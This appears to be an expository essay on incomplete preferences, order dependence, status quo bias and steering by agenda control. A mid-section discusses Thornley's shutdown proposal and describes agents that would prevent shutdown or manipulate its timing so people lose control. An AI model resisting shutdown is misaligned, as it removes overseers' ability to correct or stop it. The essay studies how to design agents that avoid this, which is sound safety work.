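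Petersen asks whether an agent with gaps can be *invulnerable*, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan, or that it ranks as exactly equal to a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

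An agent that follows this rule never ends up with a result worse than another it could have planned for. This holds whether it replans at every step, reasons backwards from its last possible choice, or commits to one plan at the start. It also holds when chance events intervene, although for an agent that replans at every step, Petersen assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The agent may still regret an earlier choice if a better offer appears that it couldn't have foreseen, but so may an agent with a complete ranking.

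### Do the gaps survive?

Petersen's proof shows that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated results. Wentworth's remaining worry is that the agent will avoid them by behaving as if it had no gaps. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and defines it as a shrinking, over repeated choices, of the set of options the agent is free to choose.

Suppose an agent with David and John's preferences chooses a plan before the first of the two random offers and judges the plan by both people's expected utilities.

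| Plan | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all vetoes | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| Pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy | 16/9 | 22/9 |
| Pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom | 20/9 | 20/9 |
| Anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom | 22/9 | 16/9 |

The agent won't keep all the vetoes, because the third plan in the table is better for both people. The last three plans are all undominated, and each follows a complete ranking of the toppings. This holds generally if the agent can randomise, because every undominated plan then maximises some weighted average of the two people's utilities, and that average ranks every topping, possibly with ties. An observer watching the agent carry out one of these plans would see no sign of a gap.

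Wentworth worries about this kind of behaviour because, if the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences, Petersen's rule has merely moved all the trammelling to the first moment. Petersen replies that the agent was free to choose any of the plans and has not come to prefer the one it chose. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water and arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. An observer can soon tell where the mule is going, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay.

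New decisions can reveal whether an agent has a gap in its preferences or ranks two options as exactly equal. Suppose an agent with a gap between pepperoni and anchovy is offered mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizzas, and never chooses mushroom. A person who ranked pepperoni and anchovy as exactly equal would do the same. If the next menu adds an anchovy pizza with a slightly better crust, that person will always take it over pepperoni, but the agent may still choose pepperoni. Petersen concludes that a complete ranking can always explain a choice after it is made but may fail to predict the next one.

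Some trammelling occurs when the agent gets options it had not considered. Suppose it chooses anchovy over pepperoni and then unexpectedly gets an offer of mushroom. It has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, but it has already turned down pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, so it always keeps the anchovy. It now seems to prefer anchovy to mushroom.

Petersen proves a limit on this effect for preferences that divide the options into separate classes. The agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. For example, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another. The agent can always choose the best option in any class, so pepperoni and anchovy both remain available however many new offers arrive. The result doesn't apply directly to the full menu, because cheese and sausage can be ranked against everything and would connect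 the classes.

Thornley concedes more than Petersen does, saying in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents following such policies act as if they were closing the gaps in their preferences over time, and that with varied enough choices they would eventually behave like agents with complete preferences. Petersen's limit suggests that this convergence need not reach the best options in different classes. That limit doesn't answer Wentworth's point about what the agent does once it has chosen a plan. How much this matters depends on whether someone wants the agent to be free to choose either option at the start, or to leave the matter alone throughout.

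### Why this matters for AI shutdown

Thornley proposes using preference gaps to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down. An agent would be trained to have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures of different lengths. Ties wouldn't work, for the same reason that mushroom and anchovy aren't tied. If an agent prefers earning $2 to earning $1 before a late shutdown, it can't rank both as equal to an early shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will therefore usually prefer one shutdown time to another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's theorem about what such preferences lead to. Under assumptions that include transitive preferences and reasoning backwards from later choices, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably prevent anyone from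 pressing it. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button.

The randomised contract threatens this plan. A comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* describes an agent that faces a 50% chance of shutdown, a 40% chance of running with a poor result and a 10% chance of running with a good one. The agent might cause shutdown in some cases and prevent it in others, keeping the chance of shutdown at 50% but making a good result 40% likely and a poor one 10% likely. People would then have lost control over when the agent was shut down, even though the overall chance had not changed.

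Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that resisting shutdown uses up time, energy or other resources. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips can spend one to make an early shutdown less likely. Resisting raises the expected total from 1.2 paperclips to 1.8, so an agent that simply maximised paperclips would resist. But an agent that compares the two actions separately for each possible length of its life prefers to allow shutdown, because that gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short life and 3 instead of 2 in the long one. Thornley argues that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. This argument depends on resistance always using up resources. The commenter who described the 50% chance of shutdown objected that seizing control of the button might use up none, or none until after the first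 possible shutdown.

In the 2025 version, Thornley expects the agents to have complete preferences once they are in use. Any realistic action leaves some chance of every possible length of life, so the agent never has to choose between futures of entirely different lengths. It would maximise expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the time of shutdown. To keep the preference gaps that lead to this behaviour, it could make a plan and stick to it, even when an agent choosing afresh might act differently. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way. Thornley says this hardly matters to a designer, who only needs to know that an agent can be trained to do it.

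## Whether order dependence is irrational

If the waiter offers only pepperoni and anchovy, David and John keep whichever he offers first. Neither thinks a pizza is better for being offered first, so it seems foolish for their choice to depend on the order. Whether it is irrational depends on what a rational agent has to avoid.

At the least, an agent shouldn't trade its way to something worse than it started with. David and John never do, because they reject any trade that makes either of them worse off.

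A stricter standard is that an agent shouldn't end in a dominated state. The pair meet it if each topping comes up at least once as an open offer, but they can fail it when offers run out or come as specific swaps. An agent without preference gaps can fail it too. Someone who ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third, and who judges each swap on its own, would also refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and so miss a later swap of anchovy for pepperoni. In other cases the gaps do cause the loss. When the waiter makes two random open offers, David and John's vetoes give both of them a lower expected utility than a contract would, whereas the person with the complete ranking ends up with the best topping offered.

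Whenever the pair can reach more than one undominated state, they plainly violate the standard that irrelevant facts shouldn't affect the outcome. But the order of offers matters only because it affects what they hold, which they keep unless they can agree on something better. They will refuse to swap pepperoni for anchovy whether it is the first offer or the tenth. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent that can't rank two options may keep one just because it already holds it.

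### The case for keeping what one has

Part of the defence of order dependence is that gaps in an agent's preferences are reasonable. Nineteenth-century economists thought people could rank any two options by comparing how much pleasure each delivers. Later economists gave up this psychology but kept assuming that rational preferences are complete. Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* that they never found another justification for the assumption.

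Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, add that a finite mind may be unable to meet the requirement, since there are infinitely many possible outcomes to rank consistently. They also describe someone who has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. They see nothing irrational in this.

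An agent must still act when it meets a gap in its preferences. If it picks freely, a series of swaps can leave it worse off, as could happen to David and John if they traded across their gaps. Bales and colleagues acknowledge this danger but leave the remedy to others. Mandler recommends sticking to the status quo.

Mandler argued in 2004 that if a reluctance to trade comes from incomplete preferences, it is consistent with self-interest and there is no reason for it to disappear. In the 2025 book, Mandler goes further and treats several findings that economists usually count as anomalies, including people's reluctance to part with what they own, as consequences of rationality.

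In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) uses the same rule to answer a puzzle from the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels. The puzzle involves twelve unpleasant experiences, ranging from a month of excruciating torture to many years with a mosquito bite. Each is a little milder than the one before but lasts long enough that it seems worse overall. If each is worse than the one before, the mosquito bite must be worse than the torture, which is absurd. Temkin suggests that "better than" might not be transitive, so the twelve experiences could form a circle.

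Handfield objects that someone who ranked the twelve experiences in a circle would struggle to act sensibly. If this person looked only at the next offer, a trader could use them as a money pump. If they looked at all twelve together, they would find each option worse than some other, so they would have no more reason to avoid the torture than the bite. Handfield finds it more plausible that some neighbouring experiences can't be ranked against each other. The ranking then has gaps but no circle, and an agent can avoid a bad sequence of choices by keeping its present option whenever it can't compare the next one with it.

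These arguments show that keeping the present option is safe, but Thornley's Caprice rule also prevents losses, and under it the final state could depend on a whim instead of on the order of offers. Keeping the present option has the advantage of requiring no forecast and no memory of what the agent has turned down. Handfield points out that real agents seldom know which choices are coming. Such agents can easily follow a rule that compares each offer only with what they have now. The drawback of this simple rule is order dependence, and nobody in the debate thinks that early offers deserve to win.

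### Choosing while holding neither

The rule doesn't help an agent that holds neither option. Suppose the waiter takes away the cheese pizza and asks David and John to choose between anchovy and pepperoni. They would rather have either than go hungry, so they have to pick one. If they pick pepperoni but would have refused to give up anchovy for it, their choice between the same two pizzas depends on how the waiter presents them. A critic can also ask whether a pizza becomes theirs when they order it, when it reaches the table or when somebody takes a bite.

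Wentworth answers that the preferences leave this choice open. The agent's choice depends on details of its internal structure that the preferences don't describe. Similarly, if an outsider offers a market $5,000 for five shares of Apple, any combination of traders could supply the shares, and they could divide the money in many ways. The traders' preferences rule out some of these arrangements, but the rules of trading have to select one of the rest.

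If this answer is right, unanimity only partly explains how the agent chooses. When the pair hold neither pizza, something else has to decide, perhaps a coin toss or who speaks first. But the pair don't contradict themselves, because they don't judge pepperoni better when the waiter offers both, or anchovy better when they already have it. Picking pepperoni commits them only to the view that it is no worse than anchovy, and they still hold that view when they later refuse to exchange anchovy for it.

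A committee already "has" a pizza if its members will get that pizza when they fail to agree. If anchovy is already in the oven and the waiter asks whether they would prefer pepperoni, a disagreement leaves them with anchovy. If he asks which pizza to put in the oven, a disagreement leaves them with nothing. Because disagreement has different results in the two cases, treating them differently isn't a framing effect. A unanimity agent has no reason to change its choice when the wording changes but the result of disagreement stays the same.

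The objection is stronger against a single person than against a group. Someone alone in the restaurant could have either pizza by asking for it, however the waiter phrases the question, and it is harder to say what would count as failing to agree with oneself. If mentioning anchovy first makes that person treat it as the status quo, the critic has a point.

### The reversal test

People often favour existing arrangements for no good reason. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. To detect it, they propose asking anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences whether decreasing it would also be bad. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad owes an explanation of why the present level can't be improved. Most levels of most quantities could be improved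 by a small change, so it would be a coincidence if the present one couldn't.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people think raising it by genetic engineering would do more harm than good, but nearly all of them would also object to lowering it. Bostrom and Ord accept that some people can meet the challenge. For instance, the United States might reasonably keep its customary units of measurement because changing to metric would be expensive, even if metric units are better.

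To apply the test to a committee, suppose David and John share an office. David is most comfortable at 19 degrees and John at 23, and each prefers temperatures closer to his favourite. At 21 degrees, David vetoes any warming and John vetoes any cooling. If asked why 21 should happen to be the best temperature, they can reply that they claim only that warming would harm David and cooling would harm John. They have no coincidence to explain, because every setting from 19 to 23 is undominated and they could defend any of them in the same way. If the room were at 16 degrees, both would agree to warm it, and they would stop somewhere in that range.

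The reversal test is aimed at people who judge that raising or lowering a quantity would make things worse. An agent with a gap in its preferences just doesn't judge either change to be better. It would show status quo bias if it mistook its refusals for a judgment that 21 degrees is better than both 20 and 22.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will dull everyone's mind, but a safe treatment can raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems obvious that people should take the treatment. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Adding fresh poison to prevent this would be absurd. But letting the poison disappear has the same consequences as enhancing intelligence would have had before the poisoning, so someone who accepts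 one has little ground for opposing the other.

Suppose David and John's office is at 21 degrees. If it will reach 23 only when they turn up the heating, David vetoes the heating and it stays at 21. If it will warm to 23 unless they switch on a fan, John vetoes the fan and it gets warmer. Preventing the change in one case and allowing it in the other would be contradictory if the pair were judging which temperature was better overall. But a unanimity agent ends up with whatever happens when its subagents can't agree to act, whether or not that preserves the existing state. This is also why David couldn't use his veto to stop the restaurant from withdrawing anchovy.

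Some philosophers defend a real preference for what already exists. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, and considers the view that people should be biased in favour of existing valuable things. Such a bias could make the order of offers matter, because whatever arrived first would become the existing thing. This defence differs from Mandler's, because a conservative of this kind might turn down a slightly better replacement for something they value, whereas David and John accept any improvement.

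### Whether a gap hides an inconsistency

Sometimes an order effect does reveal a fault in reasoning. Gold and List (2002), in *Framing as Path-Dependence*, model an agent that considers a series of propositions one at a time. For each proposition, the agent has an initial disposition, which is the judgment it would make if it considered that proposition alone. The agent then follows a simple procedure:

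1. If the propositions it has already accepted imply the new one, it accepts the new one.
2. If they imply that the new one is false, it rejects it.
3. If they imply neither, it follows its initial disposition.

Gold and List prove that the order can change the agent's verdict on a proposition P exactly when its initial dispositions are *implicitly inconsistent* about P. That is, some of the propositions it is disposed to accept imply P, while others imply not-P. With such dispositions, the agent has to accept P if the propositions that imply P come first, and not-P if those that imply not-P come first. Conversely, everything the agent accepts is either something it was disposed to accept or a consequence of such things, so if it accepts P in one order and not-P in another, its dispositions must have supported both.

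The agent need not notice the inconsistency. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody, 72% chose the certain one. Another group read the same programmes described by deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Of this group, 78% chose the gamble. Gold and List suggest that a person can accept both that it is wrong to risk saving nobody and that it is wrong to condemn people to certain death. The two principles lead to opposite choices, and the wording affects which one comes to mind first.

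Whether the theorem applies to David and John depends on what the propositions are. Suppose the propositions are the pair's joint rankings. The pair accept that pepperoni is better than mushroom, that anchovy is not better than pepperoni, and that pepperoni is not better than anchovy. These can all be true together with the rest of their rankings. Gold and List's condition therefore fails, and the pair will give the same answers whatever order the questions come in. Their final pizza still depends on the order of offers, even though their judgments stay the same.

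Treating each offer as a proposal, such as "let's have anchovy", can create an inconsistency. With cheese on the table, the pair approve each of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy when considering it alone, but they also accept that they can have only one. These dispositions can't all be satisfied, so the theorem predicts that order will matter, but it predicts the wrong pattern. Under Gold and List's procedure, the first accepted proposal excludes the other two, so a random order would lead to each topping a third of the time. David and John never finish with mushroom, and they finish with pepperoni two times out of three. The inconsistency comes from leaving out the comparison with cheese. Someone can consistently think that anchovy and pepperoni are both better than cheese.

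The theorem has more force against one person whose values conflict. Suppose Nora thinks anchovy pizza is healthier and pepperoni pizza is tastier. If she accepts both "the healthier pizza is better" and "the tastier pizza is better", her principles are implicitly inconsistent. She will judge anchovy better if she thinks of health first and pepperoni better if she thinks of taste first, and may trade either for the other. If she accepts only that a pizza is better when it is at least as healthy and as tasty as the other, and better in one of these ways, her principles are consistent and she will refuse both swaps. She then has a preference gap and behaves like David and John.

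Both versions of Nora are sensitive to order, but only the inconsistent one can lose money because of it. Gold and List discuss a study in which people chose between a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $2 and one with a 20% chance of winning $9. In a casino version, 81% of those who preferred to play the safer gamble put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Some of them repeatedly paid the experimenters to switch between the gambles without ever playing either, whereas an agent that refuses to trade across gaps in its preferences would never have paid to switch.

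### Mugs, chocolate and electricity

The best-known evidence that people tend to keep what they have comes from *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch 1989). Knetsch gave 76 students a coffee mug each and, after they had filled in a short questionnaire, offered to swap it for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Another 87 students got the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug. To trade, students in either group only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. A third group of 55 students started with nothing and chose between the mug and the chocolate.

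| Group | Ended with a mug | Ended with chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a mug | 89% | 11% |
| Started with chocolate | 10% | 90% |
| Started with neither | 56% | 44% |

If each student's ranking of the two goods didn't depend on which one they held, about 56% of each group should have ended up with a mug. Economists call the tendency to favor what one already holds the *endowment effect*, and Knetsch attributes it to people weighing losses more heavily than gains.

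Incomplete preferences would explain the result differently. The 10% who gave up chocolate for a mug and the 11% who gave up a mug for chocolate presumably had a clear preference. The remaining 79% would have kept whichever they received, so on this account about four students in five couldn't rank a mug against a chocolate bar. That is a lot for two familiar goods that sold nearby for about $5 and $6. It is less surprising if Mandler is right that unranked pairs are common, but the experiment doesn't establish that the students couldn't rank the two. They might have been nearly indifferent and seen no reason to trade, or have grown fond of the object they were given.

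Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that becoming attached to a mug as soon as one owns it may just be a fact about human emotions, and that acting on this attachment need not be irrational. They think attachment is less likely to explain the results of a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord count this as evidence of bias, but it also fits preference gaps, because many people would find it hard to say how much money a few extra power cuts are worth.

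In a second experiment, Knetsch asked students to price chocolate bars. Students who already had the bars valued them at about $1.83 on average, while students who had money valued them at about $0.90. Either incomplete preferences or a dislike of losses could explain this gap, as with other gaps between buying and selling prices. The two explanations predict the same prices but differ on whether anyone made a mistake.

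Later work has cast doubt on the loss explanation without showing that incomplete preferences are the right one. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, call Knetsch's discovery important but reject the usual view that it shows loss aversion. *Prospect theory* is Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In one version, the reference point is what people expect to have, so someone who expects that they may have to give up a mug should become more willing to trade it. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested this prediction by telling participants they might be forced to exchange, and the results went against it. A unanimity agent wouldn't become more willing to trade either, because the chance of a forced exchange doesn't change how its subagents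 rank the goods.

The size of the endowment effect also varies. Lindsay (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, repeated the exchange experiment with a control group and with groups who had first consumed, owned or chosen goods. The effect was weaker than Knetsch had found, and its strength depended on the group.

### Separating indecision from indifference

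Experiments that give everyone an item to keep can't easily separate indecision from attachment, so it helps to look at people who start with nothing. In a model by Gerasimou (2015), a single incomplete preference, which doesn't change with what people own, explains both why they keep what they have and why they put off choosing when they have nothing to keep. Attachment and fear of loss could explain why people keep what they have, but not why those with nothing put off choosing.

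The experiments by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which some participants could pay to defer, provide evidence of this second habit. Participants saw every menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but were hard to compare, with a famous brand on one and better features on another. At the end, a computer drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it, and one participant in four received the headset. These winners paid £1 in the first experiment or 50 pence in the second if they had deferred, and £4 or £6 if they changed an earlier choice.

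Someone who was indifferent had no reason to defer, because they could name any headset and stick to it for free. Deferring made sense for someone who was undecided and thought they might change their mind. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before the final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. Some still deferred in the second experiment, where participants could not try the headsets first. People who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

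Some of this indecision was temporary. Participants who had to choose every time made less consistent choices overall than those who didn't, but the difference narrowed during the experiment, which suggests that they were working out their preferences as they went. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from unresolved conflicts of value. Order dependence looks more like a temporary measure if the incompleteness is tentative, since a little thought or information might have resolved it, but there may be no better judgment to wait for if the incompleteness is assertive.

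Other results suggest that indifference is more common than Mandler thinks. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 participants choose more than one item from each of 50 menus. The items were six pairs of gift cards, each worth £20. A participant who selected everything on a menu would receive one of the pairs at random if that menu was drawn, so including a pair they liked less was risky. Gerasimou counted participants as approximately rational if removing at most 15 of their 50 choices made the rest consistent with a complete ranking, with ties allowed. One hundred participants passed, whereas the best of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random needed 25 removals. Of those who passed, 83% had at least one tie in their ranking, and the average was more than three.

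These results weaken the claim that people almost never regard two options as equal. However, gift cards of equal value are unusually likely to produce ties, because they are close to money. The design also assumes that anyone who selects two items is indifferent between them, but a person who couldn't rank them might also select both. Adding a small amount to one card would help separate the two cases.

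### What trading experience changes

People's habit of keeping what they have should survive experience if it serves their interests, but they may learn to avoid it if it's a mistake. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, cite John List's earlier finding that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market traded without the usual reluctance. This could be because people without the reluctance are the ones who become dealers. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies*, addressed this by giving people market experience in a field experiment, and found that experience alone can remove the difference between buying and selling prices. PsyPost reports a later study, co-authored by List, in which two months of paid practice at trading on eBay reduced the endowment effect in people new to trading.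 Their brain activity while trading also came to resemble that of experienced traders.

This evidence counts against Mandler's expectation that the habit will persist, at least for goods that people trade often. It doesn't show that the inexperienced traders were irrational. A dealer buys goods to sell them, and can rank any two by the price they will fetch. Mandler accepts that people form preferences easily when they are choosing the best means to a known end. Experience may therefore have given the traders preferences they lacked, instead of correcting an error. It probably wouldn't help in the same way with a choice between two careers, because most people make that choice only a few times and can't resell a career.

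Engelmann and Hollard conjecture instead that reluctance to trade comes more from uncertainty about trading itself than from uncertainty about which good one wants. A person may know they would prefer the chocolate but keep the mug because they are wary of the exchange. If the conjecture is right, much of the reluctance in these experiments does not come from incomplete preferences, and practice removes it by making trade familiar.

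On balance, the experiments suggest that preference gaps exist, mainly because people will pay to avoid choosing, but they don't show that every refusal to trade comes from one. An observer who sees someone refuse to trade a mug needs other evidence, such as whether the person would also have hesitated when holding neither good, to tell whether the refusal was sensible caution, attachment or a mistake.

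### One mind and many

Whether order dependence is irrational also depends on whose preferences conflict. Suppose a person can't rank a job at a law firm against one at a hospital, and takes the law job because that offer came first. That reason is arbitrary, but if neither job was better, any other reason for choosing would have been arbitrary too. The person has lost nothing in their own view, and nobody else has a complaint.

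For David and John, the order of offers determines who does better. If the waiter starts with anchovy, David gets his favourite of the available toppings and John gets one he ranks below mushroom. John can accept that they both acted rationally and still object that he did worse because of where the waiter happened to begin. His complaint is about fairness, and showing that the pair can't lose money doesn't answer it.

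Randomizing the order would help, but it doesn't guarantee David and John equal chances. If the waiter offers only pepperoni and anchovy, each man's favourite is equally likely to come first. With mushroom included, they end up with John's favourite two times out of three. A coin toss between the two undominated toppings would be as arbitrary as any other method, but it would give both men the same chance.

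Vetoes can also preserve an advantage that someone gained unfairly. If David ordered anchovy while John was out of the room, the unanimity rule would protect David's pizza just as much as if they had chosen it together. Each man's veto depends only on whether the next trade would make him worse off, not on how they got the current pizza.

Mandler defends keeping the status quo for individuals but doesn't recommend it to governments. When people have incomplete preferences, almost any policy can count as efficient, because almost any change makes someone worse off by at least one of their valuations. If governments acted only on improvements that everyone accepted, they would be stuck with the arbitrary programmes they inherited. Mandler proposes that governments make changes and compensate people by preserving their opportunity to make the same trades as before. Governments then don't have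 to find out preferences that people may not have.

Attachment is also a weaker excuse in public decisions. A student who has grown fond of a mug can reasonably keep it, but Bostrom and Ord argue that someone judging a policy ethically should assess its consequences, including how other people will feel about them, and not merely report a liking for the status quo.

Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to the status quo can also stop a society from learning whether an innovation works. He studies a remedy called adaptive diversification, in which a society gives different treatments to different people and adjusts the share of people receiving each one as it learns. David and John can have the same problem. If John has never tasted anchovy, his veto keeps him from finding out whether he likes it, which he could do by eating a single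 slice.

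## What control over the offers can achieve

Suppose the waiter now earns a bonus for serving David and John certain toppings. *Steering* means choosing which offers an agent gets, or in what order, so that it ends in a state the chooser wants. The waiter might steer them by ordering a fixed set of offers, withholding some, causing a temporary shortage, or owning the goods himself and setting the terms of trade. These separate powers can do different amounts of harm. David and John are myopic throughout, so they judge each offer only against the pizza they have.

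### Choosing the order

David and John start with cheese, sausage is off the menu, and the waiter has to offer each of the other toppings openly, once. If he offers anchovy first, they keep it and John gets 1 point. If he offers pepperoni first, John gets 3. The waiter can therefore determine John's score by choosing the order of the offers, without lying to anyone.

Neither man can end up below the zero points he had with cheese, but either can end up worse off, by any amount, than in another state the pair could have reached. Suppose a hotel offers a deal that pays David $1,000 and John $1, and a café offers one that pays David $1 and John $2. They can take only one, and either is better than no deal. If the café's offer comes first, they accept it, and John then vetoes the hotel's because switching would cost him a dollar. Unless David can pay John to switch, David gets $999 less than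 if the hotel's offer had come first, and John gets $1 more.

The order of offers has much less effect on an agent with a complete ranking. A person who ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom will finish with pepperoni in all six orders. The order can change such an agent's final state only if two options tie for first place, and the agent loses nothing then because it ranks them equally. But when the order decides between two options separated by a preference gap, some subagent always does worse than it would have under a different order.

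The waiter can't change the final state when one option beats all the others, as sausage does, but he may still control what happens on the way there. *No Way Out* (2025), which concerns policies that develop over time, calls a setting "agenda-independent" only if no change in the agenda can alter the path of choices. The full pizza menu isn't agenda-independent, because the order of offers affects which pizzas the pair hold before they get the sausage, which would matter if they ate a slice of each.

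A steerer has far more power over a committee that decides by majority. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study an agenda setter who adapts each proposal to the policy currently in force. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, even when voters anticipate her later proposals. The result requires a condition called manipulability, which ensures that, from any policy except her favourite, she can find a change that both she and a majority want. Dividing money meets this condition. If three voters share a sum, she can take one voter's share, give a little of it to the other two and keep the rest, then do the same to another voter. Under unanimity, the voter whose share she tried to take would veto the proposal.

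Ali and colleagues also point out that the setter benefits from bundling policies with payments or linking unrelated issues. Bundling works on a unanimity committee too, but the steerer has to compensate every member who would lose. If each point is worth a dollar and the pair hold mushroom, the waiter can get John to accept anchovy by adding a dollar for him to the offer.

### Withholding offers

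A waiter who doesn't have to make every offer can leave both people worse off than necessary. For example, he might offer mushroom, which they accept, then anchovy, which John vetoes, and never mention that the kitchen has pepperoni. They would keep the mushroom, although each would have gained a point by switching to pepperoni. If he made no offers, they would keep the cheese.

Withholding works on any agent, since nobody can accept an offer they never hear. With a committee, the waiter can also avoid serving an option that he has to offer. Suppose the manager insists that the waiter offer anchovy, but the waiter would rather save the anchovies for another table. He can offer mushroom first and rely on John to refuse the anchovy. This would fail with one person who ranked anchovy above mushroom.

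A waiter who can withhold offers doesn't need to know what David and John like. He can offer the toppings in his own order of preference, starting with his favourite, and stop as soon as the pair accept one. No other sequence of open offers can get him a better result. Any topping that the pair could reach through several trades must beat their starting pizza, by transitivity, so they would also accept it straight away. The first topping they accept is therefore the waiter's favourite among all those they could reach. Under majority rule, by contrast, a setter may need several steps to reach an outcome that voters would reject if she proposed it at the start.

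The same plan can backfire if the waiter has to make every offer. Suppose he most wants to serve mushroom, then anchovy, then pepperoni. If he makes the offers in that order, the pair accept mushroom, refuse anchovy and switch to pepperoni, which is his worst result. He would do better to start with anchovy, but to see that, he has to know that the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom and won't trade anchovy for pepperoni. Requiring him to make every open offer therefore protects the pair from a dominated result, but if he learns their tastes he can still choose among the undominated results.

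Preference gaps expose an agent to someone who controls only the order of offers, but they limit what someone who can also withhold offers can achieve. Suppose David and John hold mushroom and the waiter wants to serve them anchovy. A person who ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third would take the anchovy if the waiter didn't mention the pepperoni, but the pair would refuse it because John would veto it. More generally, a person with any complete ranking that respects the preferences David and John share would accept everything the pair would accept from the same starting point, and might also accept options that one of them would veto.

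### Causing a shortage

The earlier example of hysteresis showed that a temporary shortage can move the pair permanently from anchovy to pepperoni. A waiter who earns a bonus on pepperoni could stage such a shortage and leave David a point worse off. The waiter couldn't do this just by choosing which trades to offer, because David would veto any trade that made him worse off.

David and John can't both lose this way if the waiter restores the full menu and offers every topping again. They then end in an undominated state, so their old pizza can't be better for one of them without being worse for the other. But both can lose if he also withholds offers. For example, if he replaces their pepperoni with mushroom and never tells them that pepperoni is back, each loses a point.

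A waiter who can take pizzas away can also charge for returning them. Suppose each point is worth a dollar. He replaces the pair's pepperoni pizza with a cheese one, then offers to switch it back for $1 each. They accept, because the switch is worth $2 to David and $3 to John. He can repeat this until they run out of money.

A money pump uses only trades that the agent accepts. David and John never agreed to give up their pepperoni, so this is not a money pump, although it looks like one because they keep paying for a pizza they already had. A person with a complete ranking would pay in the same way. A rule against taking their pizza would protect David and John, and no change to their preferences could replace it.

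### Acting as the trading partner

A steerer who owns what the agent wants can also set the terms of the trade. In the barter example, Alice has 8 kilograms of rice and 2 of beans, Bob has 2 of rice and 8 of beans, and each person's utility is the product of the two quantities. Bob can offer 2 kilograms of beans for 4 of rice. Alice would end with 4 kilograms of each, which leaves her utility at 16, so she has no reason to veto the trade. Bob would have 6 of each, which raises his utility from 16 to 36.

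If Alice insists on gaining something, Bob can ask for 3.9 kilograms of rice instead. She then gets 16.4 and he gets 35.4, whereas an even split of the goods would have given each 25. After Bob's original trade, they are on the contract curve, so he will veto any later trade that would give Alice a share of the gain.

Alice gets so little because Bob makes all the offers and she considers each one on its own. A preference gap isn't the cause, since she is one person with a complete ranking of her own holdings. Bob doesn't need to know her tastes. He can start with the trade he would like most and make each new offer slightly worse for himself until she accepts. This works because she is myopic and won't hold out for something better.

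Political scientists study the same power in bargaining over laws and appointments. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, by Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, describes a model that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal and the other can veto it. When the proposer knows exactly what the other side wants, it only makes proposals the other side will accept, so vetoes never happen. The other side's favourite policy still affects the result, because it determines how far the proposer can go.

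David and John's shared office works the same way. David likes 19 degrees, John likes 23, and the room is at 16. If only John can make proposals, he will propose 22, because David finds 22 no worse than 16. If David's favourite were 18, the highest temperature John could get would be 20.

The proposer does better when the starting point is worse for the other side. If the room were at 14 degrees, David would accept anything up to 24, so John could have his favourite temperature. John therefore has a reason to switch off the heating for an hour before he proposes.

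### Selling the first offer

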